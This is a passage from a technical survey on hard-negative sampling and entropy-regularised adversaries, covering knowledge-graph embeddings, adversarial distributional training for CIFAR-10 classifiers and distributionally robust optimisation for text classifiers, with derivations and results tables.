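Many embedding models learn by contrast. A knowledge graph is a database of three-part facts such as (New Orleans, located in, Louisiana). It contains no false facts to learn from, so training makes some by replacing one part of a true fact. The true fact is the positive example and the altered one is the negative example. Write $x$ for the part that stays, $y^+$ for the correct ending and $y^-$ for the replacement. The model computes a distance $s$ for each fact, which should be small for true ones, and a common loss is

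$$l(x, y^+, y^-) = \max(0,\; m + s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)).$$

Once the wrong ending is farther away than the right one by the margin $m$, the loss is zero and so is its gradient.

The usual method draws the replacement at random. Cai and Wang (2017), in *KBGAN*, give the example of replacing Louisiana with Barack Obama. A model can reject this replacement as soon as its embeddings separate people from places, whereas rejecting Florida requires some knowledge of geography. Random draws produce far more of the easy replacements. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *NSCaching*, examined the possible wrong endings for facts in WN18, a set of relations between English word senses. At every stage of training, only a few wrong endings scored close to the right one. Random draws mostly missed them, so more and more of the training examples had a loss of exactly zero.

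Word embeddings have the same problem. A word and one of its real neighbours in a text form a positive pair, and the word and a random vocabulary item form a negative pair. Training on these pairs is called noise contrastive estimation, and its noise distribution $p_{\mathrm{nce}}$ is the same for every word.

### A mixture of random and learned negatives

Bose and colleagues kept the random sampler and added a generator $g_\phi$, a network that gives every candidate a probability depending on $x$. Negatives come from the mixture

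$$\lambda\, p_{\mathrm{nce}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, g_\phi(y \mid x).$$

In this formula $\lambda$ is a mixture weight, the share of negatives that come from the random sampler, and not the entropy coefficient of the same name. The model minimises its average loss over the mixture and the generator maximises it. Since the generator draws from a list, it learns by policy gradient, with the model's loss as the reward and the loss on the generator's most likely candidate as the baseline. Whenever the generator draws that candidate, the reward equals the baseline and the update is zero. A generator close to collapse, with 90% of its probability on one candidate, therefore gets no update from about 90% of its draws.

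Bose and colleagues describe the same exhaustion as in the arithmetic example. The model learns the few negatives that the generator samples most often, and the generator samples the others too rarely to switch to them. They expect the generator to stay stuck on these negatives rather than cycle, which leaves training to rely on the random sampler.

The fixed share of random negatives limits the harm from collapse, since training continues as it would have without a generator. It does not prevent collapse, because $p_{\mathrm{nce}}$ does not depend on $\phi$ and the generator's best choice is still the single hardest candidate. A collapsed generator also still uses computation. In the word experiments, the generator computed a probability for each of 150,000 words to supply one negative for every five random ones.

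### The entropy floor

To keep the generator spread out, Bose and colleagues penalise it by

$$R(x) = \max\big(0,\; \log k - H(g_\phi(\cdot \mid x))\big).$$

The entropy of an equal choice among $k$ candidates is $\log k$, so the penalty applies only when the generator is less varied than that. Take $k = 10$ and a generator that puts 0.9 on one of 100 candidates and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 99. Its entropy is

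$$H = -0.9\log 0.9 \;-\; 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{99} \approx 0.785,$$

and $\log 10 \approx 2.303$, so the penalty is about 1.52. Since $e^{0.785} \approx 2.2$, the generator is about as varied as an equal choice between 2.2 candidates, although it can in principle output any of the 100.

An ordinary entropy bonus rewards spread until all candidates are equally likely. With the 40,943 entities of WN18, the bonus can reach 10.6 times its coefficient, and it rewards the generator for sampling thousands of useless negatives. The entropy floor gives no reward beyond $k$ effective choices. If its weight is large enough to hold the entropy at $\log k$, the best generator still has the exponential form, but its temperature adjusts to each $x$. The designer therefore chooses an effective number of candidates, which is easier to think about than a coefficient whose effect depends on the scale of the loss.

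The softmax gives every probability, so the entropy and its gradient can be computed exactly, without waiting for the generator to draw a rare candidate. The push away from collapse still fades as collapse deepens, so a floor needs to be in place from the start. In the example, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the favourite's adjustable number $z$ is about 0.61. If the favourite had 99.9% of the probability, the penalty would be larger, at 2.29, but this gradient would be only about 0.012.

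The entropy floor also applies to each $x$ separately, so a generator could satisfy a floor of $k = 10$ by offering the same ten words as negatives for every word in the vocabulary.

Another possible remedy is to let the generator learn from the random negatives as well. This is off-policy learning, because the negatives come from a different distribution, so the update has to weight each one by $g_\phi(y^- \mid x)/p_{\mathrm{nce}}(y^-)$. If the generator gives a candidate almost no probability, the weight is almost zero, and a random draw of that candidate changes almost nothing however high its loss. With this weighting, the expected update is identical to the ordinary policy gradient. Random samples can therefore make the estimate less noisy, but they can't change the average direction of the update, so Bose and colleagues used them only in combination with the entropy floor.

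### True pairs labelled as negatives

A replacement sometimes produces a true fact. If an actor appeared in many films, replacing one film with another may give a correct statement that training then labels as false. These false negatives are the invalid examples in this setting. A random sampler seldom picks one, but a generator that selects for high loss tends to pick them, because a good model gives true facts small distances, and a negative with a small distance has a high loss. The model can never satisfy both labels, since training reduces the fact's distance when it appears as a positive and increases it when it appears as a negative.

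Bose and colleagues keep the training facts in a lookup table and check each negative against it. If the negative is a known fact, it gets zero weight in the model's update, and a large penalty replaces its reward in the generator's update. Without the penalty, the generator could keep getting high rewards for true facts that have no effect on the model's update, which would waste computation.

The table can't filter out true facts that are missing from the graph. Moon (2026), in *How Many and How Much?*, estimates their number by assuming that every true fact has the same chance of being recorded. Suppose that chance is 80% and a graph of 14,541 entities lists 40 films for an actor. The estimate is then 50 films in all, ten of them missing. A random draw from the unlisted entities picks one of the ten about 0.07% of the time, but a generator with access to the whole list can put all its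 probability on those ten. The entropy floor doesn't prevent this, because an equal spread over ten films has an entropy of exactly $\log 10$ and incurs no penalty at $k = 10$. Bose and colleagues expect the floor to reduce false negatives by spreading the generator's choices, which is right when there are only one or two.

Cai and Wang dealt with the same danger by weakening their generator, which chooses among only 20 random candidates. In this example, those candidates include a missing film about 1.4% of the time. They tried sets of 5 to 50 candidates, and 20 worked best, even though a larger set would have contained harder negatives.

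### Results on three tasks

Bose and colleagues tested the mixture on word embeddings, on hypernym pairs (such as "dog" and "animal", where the first is a kind of the second) and on missing facts in WN18. The word-embedding scores are rank correlations with human judgements of similarity, multiplied by 100. For WN18, the model ranks all candidate endings for each fact. The mean reciprocal rank is an average in which a correct answer counts as 1 if ranked first, 1/2 if ranked second, and so on.

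| Task | Measure | Random negatives | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of rare words | Correlation × 100 | 18.90 | 32.71 |
| Similarity in WordSim-353 | Correlation × 100 | 31.35 | 55.00 |
| Hypernyms | Accuracy | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| Missing facts in WN18 | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.527 | 0.792 |
| Missing facts in WN18 | Correct answer in top ten | 94.7% | 94.5% |

The word-embedding results were measured after a single pass over English Wikipedia, so they show faster early learning but don't show whether random negatives would catch up with more training. Without the random sampler, the generator scored 29.96 on rare words and 58.05 on WordSim-353, and the WordSim-353 score was better than the mixture's. Including random negatives is therefore a safeguard, but it doesn't always improve the result.

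They also fine-tuned GloVe, ready-made word embeddings, in three sizes. Scores on WordSim-353 rose by 6 to 11 points, but on rare words the smallest version gained 1.6 points and the two larger ones lost slightly. They did not fine-tune any version on random negatives alone, so it is unclear whether the generator caused the gains.

On WN18, the correct answer was nearly always in the top ten even without hard negatives. Adding them raised its rank within the top ten, as expected if the model had been confusing it with a few close alternatives.

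Bose and colleagues tested the entropy term separately by training several versions on WN18, with and without the entropy floor, the baseline and the off-policy samples. All of them beat random negatives, and those with the floor clearly beat those without it. This is direct evidence that the floor helps, but it comes from validation curves on one dataset, and the table of test scores includes only versions with the floor. They do not state the values of $k$ or $\lambda$. Adding off-policy samples lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.792 to 0.768. In the hypernym task, the loss on generated negatives at first fell faster than the loss on random ones, as it would under collapse. The problem disappeared when they added the floor and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) together, so that comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

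Cai and Wang's results complicate the case for an explicit entropy term. Their generator had no such term, yet it raised the mean reciprocal rank on WN18 from 0.494 to as much as 0.779, a slightly larger gain than Bose and colleagues achieved with the same kind of embedding model. This is probably because the generator chose from random candidate sets, which kept its output varied. Even a generator that always picks the highest-scoring of 20 freshly drawn WN18 entities produces output as varied as a uniform choice among about 5,300 entities. But the method was fragile, reaching only 0.613 when Zhang and colleagues ran the published code with a different generator and 50 candidates.

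### Hard negatives without a trained generator

Later work on knowledge graphs mostly dropped the generator. Zhang and colleagues keep a cache of 50 hard negatives for each incomplete fact. At each step they add 50 random candidates, then keep 50 of the 100, favouring high scores through the same exponential formula that an entropy term produces. The cache raised the mean reciprocal rank on WN18 to 0.80. Drawing evenly from the cache gave better results than always taking its hardest member, because it repeated the same negatives less often.

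*RotatE* (2019) uses neither a cache nor a learned adversary. It draws negatives at random and weights each one in the loss by a softmax of the model's own scores. These weights are the entropy-regularised adversary's solution, computed directly over a small random sample, so there are no adversary parameters to collapse. In Moon's comparison on FB15k-237, a graph of general facts, the embedding model TransE had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.293 with random negatives and 0.330 with these weights. Cai and Wang's method reached 0.278 with TransE in their own experiments and 0.294 when Zhang and colleagues ran it. Moon's method reached 0.347, partly by drawing fewer negatives for incomplete facts that already have many known answers, where missing answers are most likely.

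Search engines that compare embeddings of queries and documents also train on hard negatives. They usually find these by searching the collection for high-ranking passages that nobody has labelled as relevant. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports one estimate that 70% of such passages were actually relevant. The survey describes two remedies, which correspond to the generator's two problems. Some systems draw negatives from different clusters of documents to make them more varied, and others use a slower, more accurate model to remove probable false negatives.

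*Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) uses a simpler filter for searching page images. It takes the pages most similar to the query as negatives, but only if their similarity is below 95% of the correct page's. This limit can exclude relevant pages that aren't listed in any lookup table, but it can also discard some of the hardest genuine negatives.

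## Perturbed images for training robust classifiers

The adversaries in the embedding experiments choose from a finite list, so a softmax gives every probability and the entropy can be computed directly. Image perturbations can't be listed this way, because every colour value can change by any amount up to a limit. For their method, adversarial distributional training, Dong and colleagues tried three ways of representing a distribution over perturbations. Two have a simple formula for the probability density, but the third doesn't, so they had to maximise a substitute for its entropy.

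Dong and colleagues wanted to reduce classifiers' overfitting to the attack used in training. One classifier, trained on one-step perturbations, correctly classified 79.86% of CIFAR-10 test images under a one-step attack but only 0.12% under a 20-step attack. Feature scattering, a published defence, achieved 70.85% under the 20-step attack but only 37.45% under an attack on the classifier's internal representations. Dong and colleagues expected a classifier trained on a whole distribution of perturbations to have fewer such weaknesses.

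### The objective and the limit on perturbation size

For training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{p_i \in \mathcal{P}} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p_i}\big[L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)\big] + \lambda H(p_i) \Big\}.$$

Each image has its own distribution $p_i$ of perturbations $\delta$. Every distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ puts all its probability inside $S$, the set of perturbations that change no colour value by more than $\epsilon$. For CIFAR-10, $\epsilon$ is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Without the entropy term, the best $p_i$ puts all its probability on a single perturbation, as in ordinary adversarial training.

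This hard limit keeps every image valid at any value of $\lambda$, so the only drawback of a large $\lambda$ is that the images become easier to classify. The most spread-out distribution on $S$ is uniform random noise, which a classifier handles far more easily than a deliberate perturbation.

Dong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, but anyone reusing that coefficient needs to know whether it multiplies a sum or an average over colour values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if the adversary perturbs them independently, the entropy is a sum over all of them. Halving the spread of every value lowers that sum by $3072 \log 2 \approx 2129$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, this lowers the adversary's objective by 21, while an even guess among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. An adversary trained on that objective would produce little more than noise, yet the learned perturbations were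 about as damaging as a strong gradient attack. Presumably the coefficient multiplied an average, in which case the same halving lowers the objective by only 0.007.

### When the classifier's gradient is correct

Write $J(p, \theta)$ for the quantity in braces and $\rho(\theta)$ for its maximum over $\mathcal{P}$. The theorem of Dong and colleagues gives the rate at which $\rho$ changes when the classifier's parameters move in a direction $v$:

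$$\rho'(\theta; v) = \sup_{p \in \mathcal{P}^*(\theta)} v^\top \nabla_\theta J(p, \theta),$$

where $\mathcal{P}^*(\theta)$ contains every distribution that reaches the maximum. If only one distribution $p^*$ does, the gradient of $\rho$ is simply $\nabla_\theta J(p^*, \theta)$, so training the classifier on samples from $p^*$ is correct.

The theorem assumes that $J$ is continuously differentiable in $\theta$. This fails at the kinks in common network units, but a random point almost never lands on one. The theorem also assumes that the densities in $\mathcal{P}$ share an upper bound and a limit on how abruptly they change. This excludes sequences of distributions that narrow towards a point mass, which has no density. The proof also uses an unstated requirement that $\mathcal{P}$ contain its own limits. Together, these conditions on $\mathcal{P}$ make it compact, which Danskin's theorem,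 the standard result behind adversarial training, requires.

The entropy term guarantees a single maximiser only if the adversary can use any distribution. A restricted adversary may still have several. Suppose that a classifier has a loss of 1 when two pixels both get brighter or both get darker, and a loss of 0 when one gets brighter and the other darker. An adversary that perturbs the pixels independently gets an average loss of 0.5 if it chooses each direction half the time. It does better by nearly always brightening both or nearly always darkening both, and these two options are equally good. At such a tie $\rho$ has a kink, and the theorem gives only directional derivatives.

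Like the earlier proof for single perturbations, the theorem covers only exact maximisers, and in practice the adversary stops short of one.

### Three adversaries

The simplest of the three adversaries fits a separate Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each image. It draws a standard Gaussian number $r$ for each colour value, shifts and stretches it, and squashes the result into the permitted range:

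$$\delta = \epsilon \tanh(\mu + \sigma r).$$

The mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ are the adjustable parameters. Because the randomness sits in $r$, which does not depend on them, the gradient of the loss runs back through $\delta$ to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The negative log-density of one colour value, whose average is the entropy, is

$$\frac{r^2}{2} + \frac{\log 2\pi}{2} + \log \sigma + \log\!\big(1 - \tanh^2(\mu + \sigma r)\big) + \log \epsilon.$$

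The term $\log\sigma$ rewards a wider distribution. The term with $\tanh^2$ becomes very negative when $\mu + \sigma r$ is far from zero, because squashing then concentrates the probability near the edge of the range. The entropy term thus discourages the extreme values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that would break the theorem's assumption on the densities. Dong and colleagues prove that the assumption holds when $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stay within fixed bounds, and suggest clipping any value that falls outside them.

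Fitting takes seven gradient steps per image, with the gradient averaged over five random draws at each step. With the optimiser's momentum settings at zero, a step moves every parameter up or down by about 0.3, depending on the sign of its gradient, much like a step of the projected gradient attack. Seven steps can take $\mu$ from 0 to 2.1, and since $\tanh 2.1 \approx 0.97$, the perturbation can come close to its limit. The five draws make training take nearly five times as long as training against a seven-step gradient attack. The adversary starts afresh for each image, as the projected gradient attack does.

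To save time, a second version trains one network to output $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for any image. This Gaussian network takes as input the image and the loss gradients at the image and at a one-step perturbation of it. Training draws one sample per image and updates the network and the classifier simultaneously. It is nearly twice as fast as training with the seven-step attack. The density formula stays the same, so the entropy is still easy to estimate.

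Both versions perturb each colour value independently, so they cannot represent a distribution in which two values become either both brighter or both darker. The remaining adversary is a generator $g_\phi(z; x)$ that turns the image, the same two gradients and 64 random numbers $z$ into a perturbation. Since all the colour values depend on the same $z$, they can vary together.

### Entropy without a density

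Calculating this generator's entropy requires the density of each perturbation, and hence all the values of $z$ that could have produced it, but there is no practical way to find them from the network. A more basic obstacle is that varying 64 numbers traces out at most a 64-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space. That surface has no volume, so the perturbations have no ordinary density in the full space, and Dong and colleagues could not show that the generator satisfies their theorem's assumptions.

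They used a substitute that Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017) had introduced in *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks*. It starts by imagining a very narrow Gaussian blur of fixed width around each output. For a given image, the entropy of the perturbation is then

$$H(\delta) = H(z) - H(z \mid \delta) + H(\delta \mid z).$$

The entropy of the noise, $H(z)$, is fixed in advance, and $H(\delta \mid z)$ is the constant entropy of the blur, so only $H(z \mid \delta)$ can change. This term measures the uncertainty about $z$ given the perturbation. Raising the entropy of the perturbations therefore means making the noise easier to recover from them.

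The exact doubt is also out of reach, so a further network $q_\psi$ learns to guess $z$ from $\delta$. Its guesses give the bound

$$-H(z \mid \delta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log q_\psi(z \mid g_\phi(z; x))\big],$$

because the difference between the two sides is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. The generator and $q_\psi$ train together to maximise the classifier's loss plus $\lambda$ times the right-hand side.

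For example, if the noise has only four equally likely values and the generator maps them all to the same perturbation, $q_\psi$ can do no better than assign each value a probability of 1/4, which gives an average log-probability of −1.39. If the generator maps them to four distinguishable perturbations, $q_\psi$ can assign probability 1 to the correct value, and the average is 0. The difference equals the entropy of a uniform choice among four values.

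But distinguishable perturbations may not differ in any way that affects the classifier. The generator could repeat one perturbation and add a faint code for $z$ in a few pixels. The imagined blur should hide a code fainter than its width, but training does not apply the blur, so $q_\psi$ receives the exact output. The bound can therefore reward variety that barely helps train the classifier. The bound can also be loose, because $q_\psi$ outputs a single Gaussian, which fits badly if two distant values of $z$ lead to the same perturbation.

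The variational bound went wrong when Dai and colleagues trained a GAN on points from two clusters, one with 90% of the data and the other with 10%. With an entropy term, the discriminator should learn how probable each region is, but it rated the rarer cluster as more probable. The generator's samples still looked right. An alternative that pushes each sample away from the average of its nearest neighbours in the batch got the proportions right. But it depends on distances between whole images, which are unreliable in high dimensions, and Dai and colleagues went back to the variational bound for colour photographs.

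*GANs with Variational Entropy Regularizers* (2020) also replaces a generator's entropy with the mutual information between its noise and its output, the quantity the bound is derived from.

Adding real noise removes the problem of the missing density. Dieng and colleagues (2019), in *Prescribed Generative Adversarial Networks*, let the generator output a mean image $\mu_\eta(z)$ and then add Gaussian noise with a learned standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. The pooled output is a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians, and its density exists everywhere. They still can't compute the entropy, but training needs only its gradient, which depends on

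$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\left[-\frac{x - \mu_\eta(z)}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

The average is over the values of $z$ that could have produced $x$. The $z$ that did produce it is known, and a short random walk from there, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, generates others. Two samples were enough in practice. Unlike the variational bound, this estimate has no systematic error.

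The noise level $\sigma$ needs both an upper and a lower limit. Dieng and colleagues add the same noise to the real images, so a large $\sigma$ makes real and generated images indistinguishable and the discriminator useless. If $\sigma$ is too small, the $1/\sigma^2$ in the gradient outweighs everything else. They kept $\sigma$ between 0.001 and 0.3 in their main test, which used images made of three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations.

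| $\lambda$ | Combinations produced, of 1,000 | KL divergence between generated and real proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418.2 | 4.151 |
| 0.000001 | 989.8 | 0.239 |
| 0.01 | 999.6 | 0.115 |
| 0.05 | 999.4 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 999.4 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 907.0 | 0.831 |

An ordinary GAN of the same design produced 392 combinations, so almost all of the improvement came from the entropy term rather than the noise. At 0.5 the entropy term outweighed the fit to the data and some combinations disappeared again. The usable range is wide, but these generators also have a discriminator that pulls them towards real images, which an adversary in min-max training lacks.

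The Gaussian network of Dong and colleagues already uses half of this technique, since it adds noise of a learned width to a learned mean. Feeding it $z$ as well would let colour values vary together and keep the density, but every training step would then need the random walk. They leave more direct estimates of the entropy gradient to future work.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Dong and colleagues tested each classifier with six attacks: a one-step attack, gradient attacks of 20 and 100 steps, one with momentum, one aimed at the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, and the attack on internal representations. In the last column of the table, an image counts as correct only if the classifier classifies it correctly under all six.

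| Adversary in training | Unperturbed | One-step attack | 100-step attack | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.81% | 12.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step gradient attack | 86.91% | 58.30% | 49.40% | 48.26% |
| Gaussian fitted to each image | 86.89% | 60.41% | 51.69% | 50.56% |
| Gaussian network | 87.82% | 62.42% | 51.26% | 50.04% |
| Noise-fed generator | 88.00% | 64.89% | 51.23% | 49.81% |
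| Network with one perturbation per image | 88.15% | 65.50% | 47.14% | – |

All three distributional adversaries beat standard adversarial training, by 1.6 to 2.3 points in the last column. They also beat it on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of house numbers. Attacks that used the classifier's gradients were more successful than attacks that didn't, which suggests that the gain is not due to gradient masking, where a classifier merely makes its gradients useless to an attacker.

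The bottom row gives the closest test of what a distribution adds to a learned adversary. It uses the same classifier and generator designs, but follows the method of *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, in which a network maps each image to a single perturbation. Under the 100-step attack, the classifiers trained against distributions did about four points better than this baseline. However, Dong and colleagues could not reproduce that method's published results, and they trained the baseline with their own settings.

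The classifier trained against the single-perturbation network is the most accurate under the one-step attack, but its accuracy falls by 18 points between the one-step and the 100-step attack. The drop is 14 points for the noise-fed generator, 11 for the Gaussian network, and 9 for the per-image Gaussian or the seven-step attack. Classifiers trained against networks therefore compare best under the weakest attack. All three networks learn to turn gradients at one or two points into a perturbation, and their classifiers may be overfitting to attacks of that kind. Training against a distribution of perturbations reduces this weakness but does not remove it.

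The per-image Gaussian also generally gives the most robust classifier. Dong and colleagues suspect that a single network lacks the capacity to find the right region for every image. The noise-fed generator is more flexible than the Gaussian network but did no better, possibly because the entropy bound is loose or because the generator is hard to train.

### Variety and the entropy coefficient

To measure how varied the perturbations were, Dong and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained classifier on 100 test images. Perturbations from the per-image Gaussian were 1.95 apart on average, compared with 1.56 for the gradient attack with random restarts. The Gaussian attack was also no weaker. A classifier from standard adversarial training got 49.97% of images right under the Gaussian attack and 50.03% under the 20-step gradient attack. However, the Gaussian attack used much more computation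 because it took ten draws per step.

Distance is only a rough stand-in for entropy. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution on $S$, yet with a limit of 8/255, two points drawn from it lie about 1.42 apart on average, closer than either attack's perturbations. Successful perturbations tend to push many colour values to their limits, and points near the corners of a box are far apart even if there are few of them. We can therefore conclude from the figure of 1.95 that the samples differ, but not how many different attacks the distribution contains. The figure also does not cover the two network adversaries, for which collapse is the greater danger.

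The most direct test of the entropy term is a sweep of $\lambda$ over 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 with the Gaussian network. Entropy rose with $\lambda$, and robustness generally rose too, then fell when $\lambda$ was too large. One would expect this pattern if a little spread exposes more weaknesses and too much turns the attack into noise. Because the sweep includes $\lambda = 0$, it separates the effect of the entropy term from the effect of using a random adversary.

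### How much of the gain survives a better baseline

Standard adversarial training improves with early stopping and a suitable penalty on large parameters. When Dong and colleagues adopted a recipe with both and used a larger classifier, the accuracy of standard adversarial training under the 100-step attack rose from 49.40% to 54.20%. Under the same recipe, the per-image Gaussian reached 55.01%, the Gaussian network 54.58% and the noise-fed generator 54.43%, so the gain from learning a distribution shrank to between 0.2 and 0.8 points. An accuracy near 54% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Comparing classifiers on the same images reduces that uncertainty, but variation between training seeds adds to it, and Dong and colleagues report only one result per method.

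The gains were larger with TRADES, a training loss that penalises differences between the classifier's predictions on clean and perturbed images. At the setting that favours robustness, accuracy under all six attacks was 52.64% for TRADES alone and 53.66% to 54.21% with the distributions. At the setting that favours accuracy on clean images, accuracy under the attacks rose from 47.75% to as much as 50.78%, and here the Gaussian network beat the per-image version. The distributions therefore helped fairly consistently, but the size of the gain depended on the rest of the training setup.

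All these accuracies are upper limits, because adding another attack to the set of six can only lower them. The set does not include AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks that later became a common standard for comparing image defences. With gaps this small, a stronger attack could change the ranking, as it did for feature scattering.

### Sampling without a trained adversary

Jagatap and colleagues use noisy gradient sampling, so they have no adversary network that could collapse. When they based the distance penalty on the largest change to any colour value, the penalty's gradient acted on only one value at a time, and training failed to converge. They replaced the penalty with clipping at the last step, which again puts a hard limit on perturbation size.

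Jagatap and colleagues' classifier reached 57.23% accuracy under a 20-step attack on CIFAR-10. Published classifiers of the same design reached 56.80% with early-stopped adversarial training, 56.61% with TRADES and 57.39% with MART, another modified loss. Adversarial training without early stopping reached only 47.04%, so the stopping point mattered far more than the choice among these methods. Jagatap and colleagues also chose their stopping point by accuracy on attacked test images, which makes their figure slightly optimistic.

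It is doubtful that entropy had much to do with the result. Each sampling step has the form

$$x' \leftarrow x' + \eta' \nabla U(x') + \sqrt{2\eta'}\, s\, \xi,$$

where $U$ is the exponent of the target distribution, $\eta'$ the step size and $\xi$ standard Gaussian noise. With small steps and enough time, the samples follow a distribution proportional to $\exp(U/s^2)$. Setting $s = 1$ gives the intended distribution, but the CIFAR-10 experiment used $s = 0.001$, which corresponds to an entropy coefficient of one millionth. Over its ten steps of size 0.007, the noise adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.0004 per colour value, roughly 1% of the permitted change. Nearly all the variety must then come from the random starting point, as it does in the projected gradient attack.

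Even so, the sampler was the weaker attack. Their classifier got 59.69% of images right under 20 sampling steps and 57.23% under the 20-step gradient attack. When they raised the limit on perturbation size by half, accuracy fell to 47.53% and 39.37% respectively.

The experiments with a smaller network used much stronger noise and aimed for robustness to changes of limited total size. The classifier trained with the sampler was 64.53% accurate under a ten-step attack, compared with 61.03% for a TRADES classifier trained with noise. TRADES did better with randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over many noisy copies of an image and can prove that no small change would alter the answer. Its provable accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 55.41% for the sampler.

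## Shifted text data for training robust language classifiers

Perturbed images stay valid if the changes are kept within a limit, but sentences have no equivalent limit. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) avoids this problem by training the classifier only on real examples. The adversary is a language model that assigns each sentence a probability, and these probabilities determine how much weight each example gets in training.

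The purpose is to protect a classifier against a change in the mix of its data. A classifier that detects abusive tweets can have a high average accuracy and still do badly on a dialect that makes up a small part of the training set. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains for the worst mix instead of the observed one:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}[L(\theta, x, y)].$$

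The uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the distributions that the classifier should handle. A set that is too small misses the shift that occurs in use, while one that is too large includes distributions on which no classifier could do well.

### The target distribution

Michel and colleagues let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every distribution $q_\phi$ that their language model can represent with $\mathrm{KL}(q_\phi\,\|\,p) \le \kappa$. Here $p$ is the distribution of the real data and $q$ is the adversary's, whereas the earlier formulas use the letters the other way round. An entropy term would reward the adversary for generating nonsense. The KL limit instead restricts it to text that occurs under $p$, so it can only change how often each text appears.

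There is no practical way to move a large network's parameters to the nearest point inside such a limit. Michel and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty whose weight, the temperature $\tau$, stays fixed. The adversary then maximises $\mathbb{E}_q[L] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, the same KL-penalised objective as before with $\tau$ in place of $\lambda$. The best adversary is therefore the real data reweighted by the exponential of the loss,

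$$q^*(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)\,e^{L(\theta,x,y)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{L/\tau}\right],$$

and maximising the objective is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$.

### Fitting the language model to the target

Training the adversary by policy gradient on sentences sampled from it gives gradient estimates that vary a lot from batch to batch. The formula for $q^*$ also requires the true density $p$, which is unknown. A classifier trained on the sampled sentences would also learn from any that are unrealistic or mislabelled.

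Michel and colleagues changed both halves of the game. The classifier trains on real examples, each weighted by $q_\phi(x,y)/q_{\phi_0}(x,y)$, where $\phi_0$ is the language model's state after ordinary training on the same data. The ratio is 1 at the start, so the first step is the same as in ordinary training. The adversary minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,q_\phi)$, which apart from a constant equals

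$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\!\left[\frac{e^{L(\theta,x,y)/\tau}}{Z}\,\log q_\phi(x,y)\right].$$

This is the usual language model loss with more weight on hard examples. It can be computed from real examples alone, with $Z$ estimated by a running average over recent batches.

The two directions agree only if the language model can match $q^*$ exactly, and Michel and colleagues call the swap "a rather crude approximation". The swap probably still helps against collapse, because the reversed divergence grows large when $q_\phi$ gives little probability to anything common under $q^*$. This favours an adversary that covers the whole target over one that covers only part of it.

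They compared the alternatives on a toy problem with two clusters of points, one 50 times as common as the other. The adversary was a single Gaussian with a movable centre. Plain gradient ascent diverged every time and left the classifier at about 50%, which is chance. Since the KL divergence between two such Gaussians has a simple formula, they could also enforce a hard limit on it. This limit raised accuracy on the worse cluster to 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points over ten runs. Fitting the adversary to $q^*$ gave 64.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

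### Accuracy on the worst group

The main experiments used three text datasets. BiasedSST contains film reviews, with the word "so" and a comma added to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. A classifier can then do well on average by looking for "so". DWMW17 and FDCL18 contain tweets labelled for hateful or abusive language. The test groups the reviews by label and presence of "so", and the tweets by label and dialect, with dialect estimated by an automatic classifier. Training uses these groups only in the last row of the table, where the adversary weights them.

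Each cell gives accuracy on the worst group, then average accuracy, in per cent.

| Training method | BiasedSST | DWMW17 | FDCL18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2 / 95.1 | 53.2 / 69.4 | 19.6 / 81.6 |
| Adversary that mixes topics | 5.2 / 95.0 | 45.3 / 61.7 | 16.5 / 80.5 |
| Weights computed from each example's loss | 28.1 / 92.5 | 54.1 / 70.5 | 17.5 / 81.2 |
| Language-model adversary | 35.0 / 84.2 | 69.1 / 69.7 | 30.3 / 79.9 |
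| Groups known in training | 67.7 / 77.9 | 74.5 / 65.8 | 55.2 / 72.4 |

The language-model adversary gave the best worst-group accuracy of any method that was not given the groups. The gain on DWMW17 was large and came with no loss of average accuracy. The gains on BiasedSST and FDCL18 are less certain, because the standard deviations over five runs were about 9 and 10 points, respectively.

The adversary did not have to be a good language model, because it only has to rank real reviews, not write new ones. Michel and colleagues repeated the BiasedSST experiment with a smaller network whose perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely choices for each token, was 227 instead of 49.8. Worst-group accuracy was 43.7%, higher than with the better language model.

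### The temperature and the stopping point

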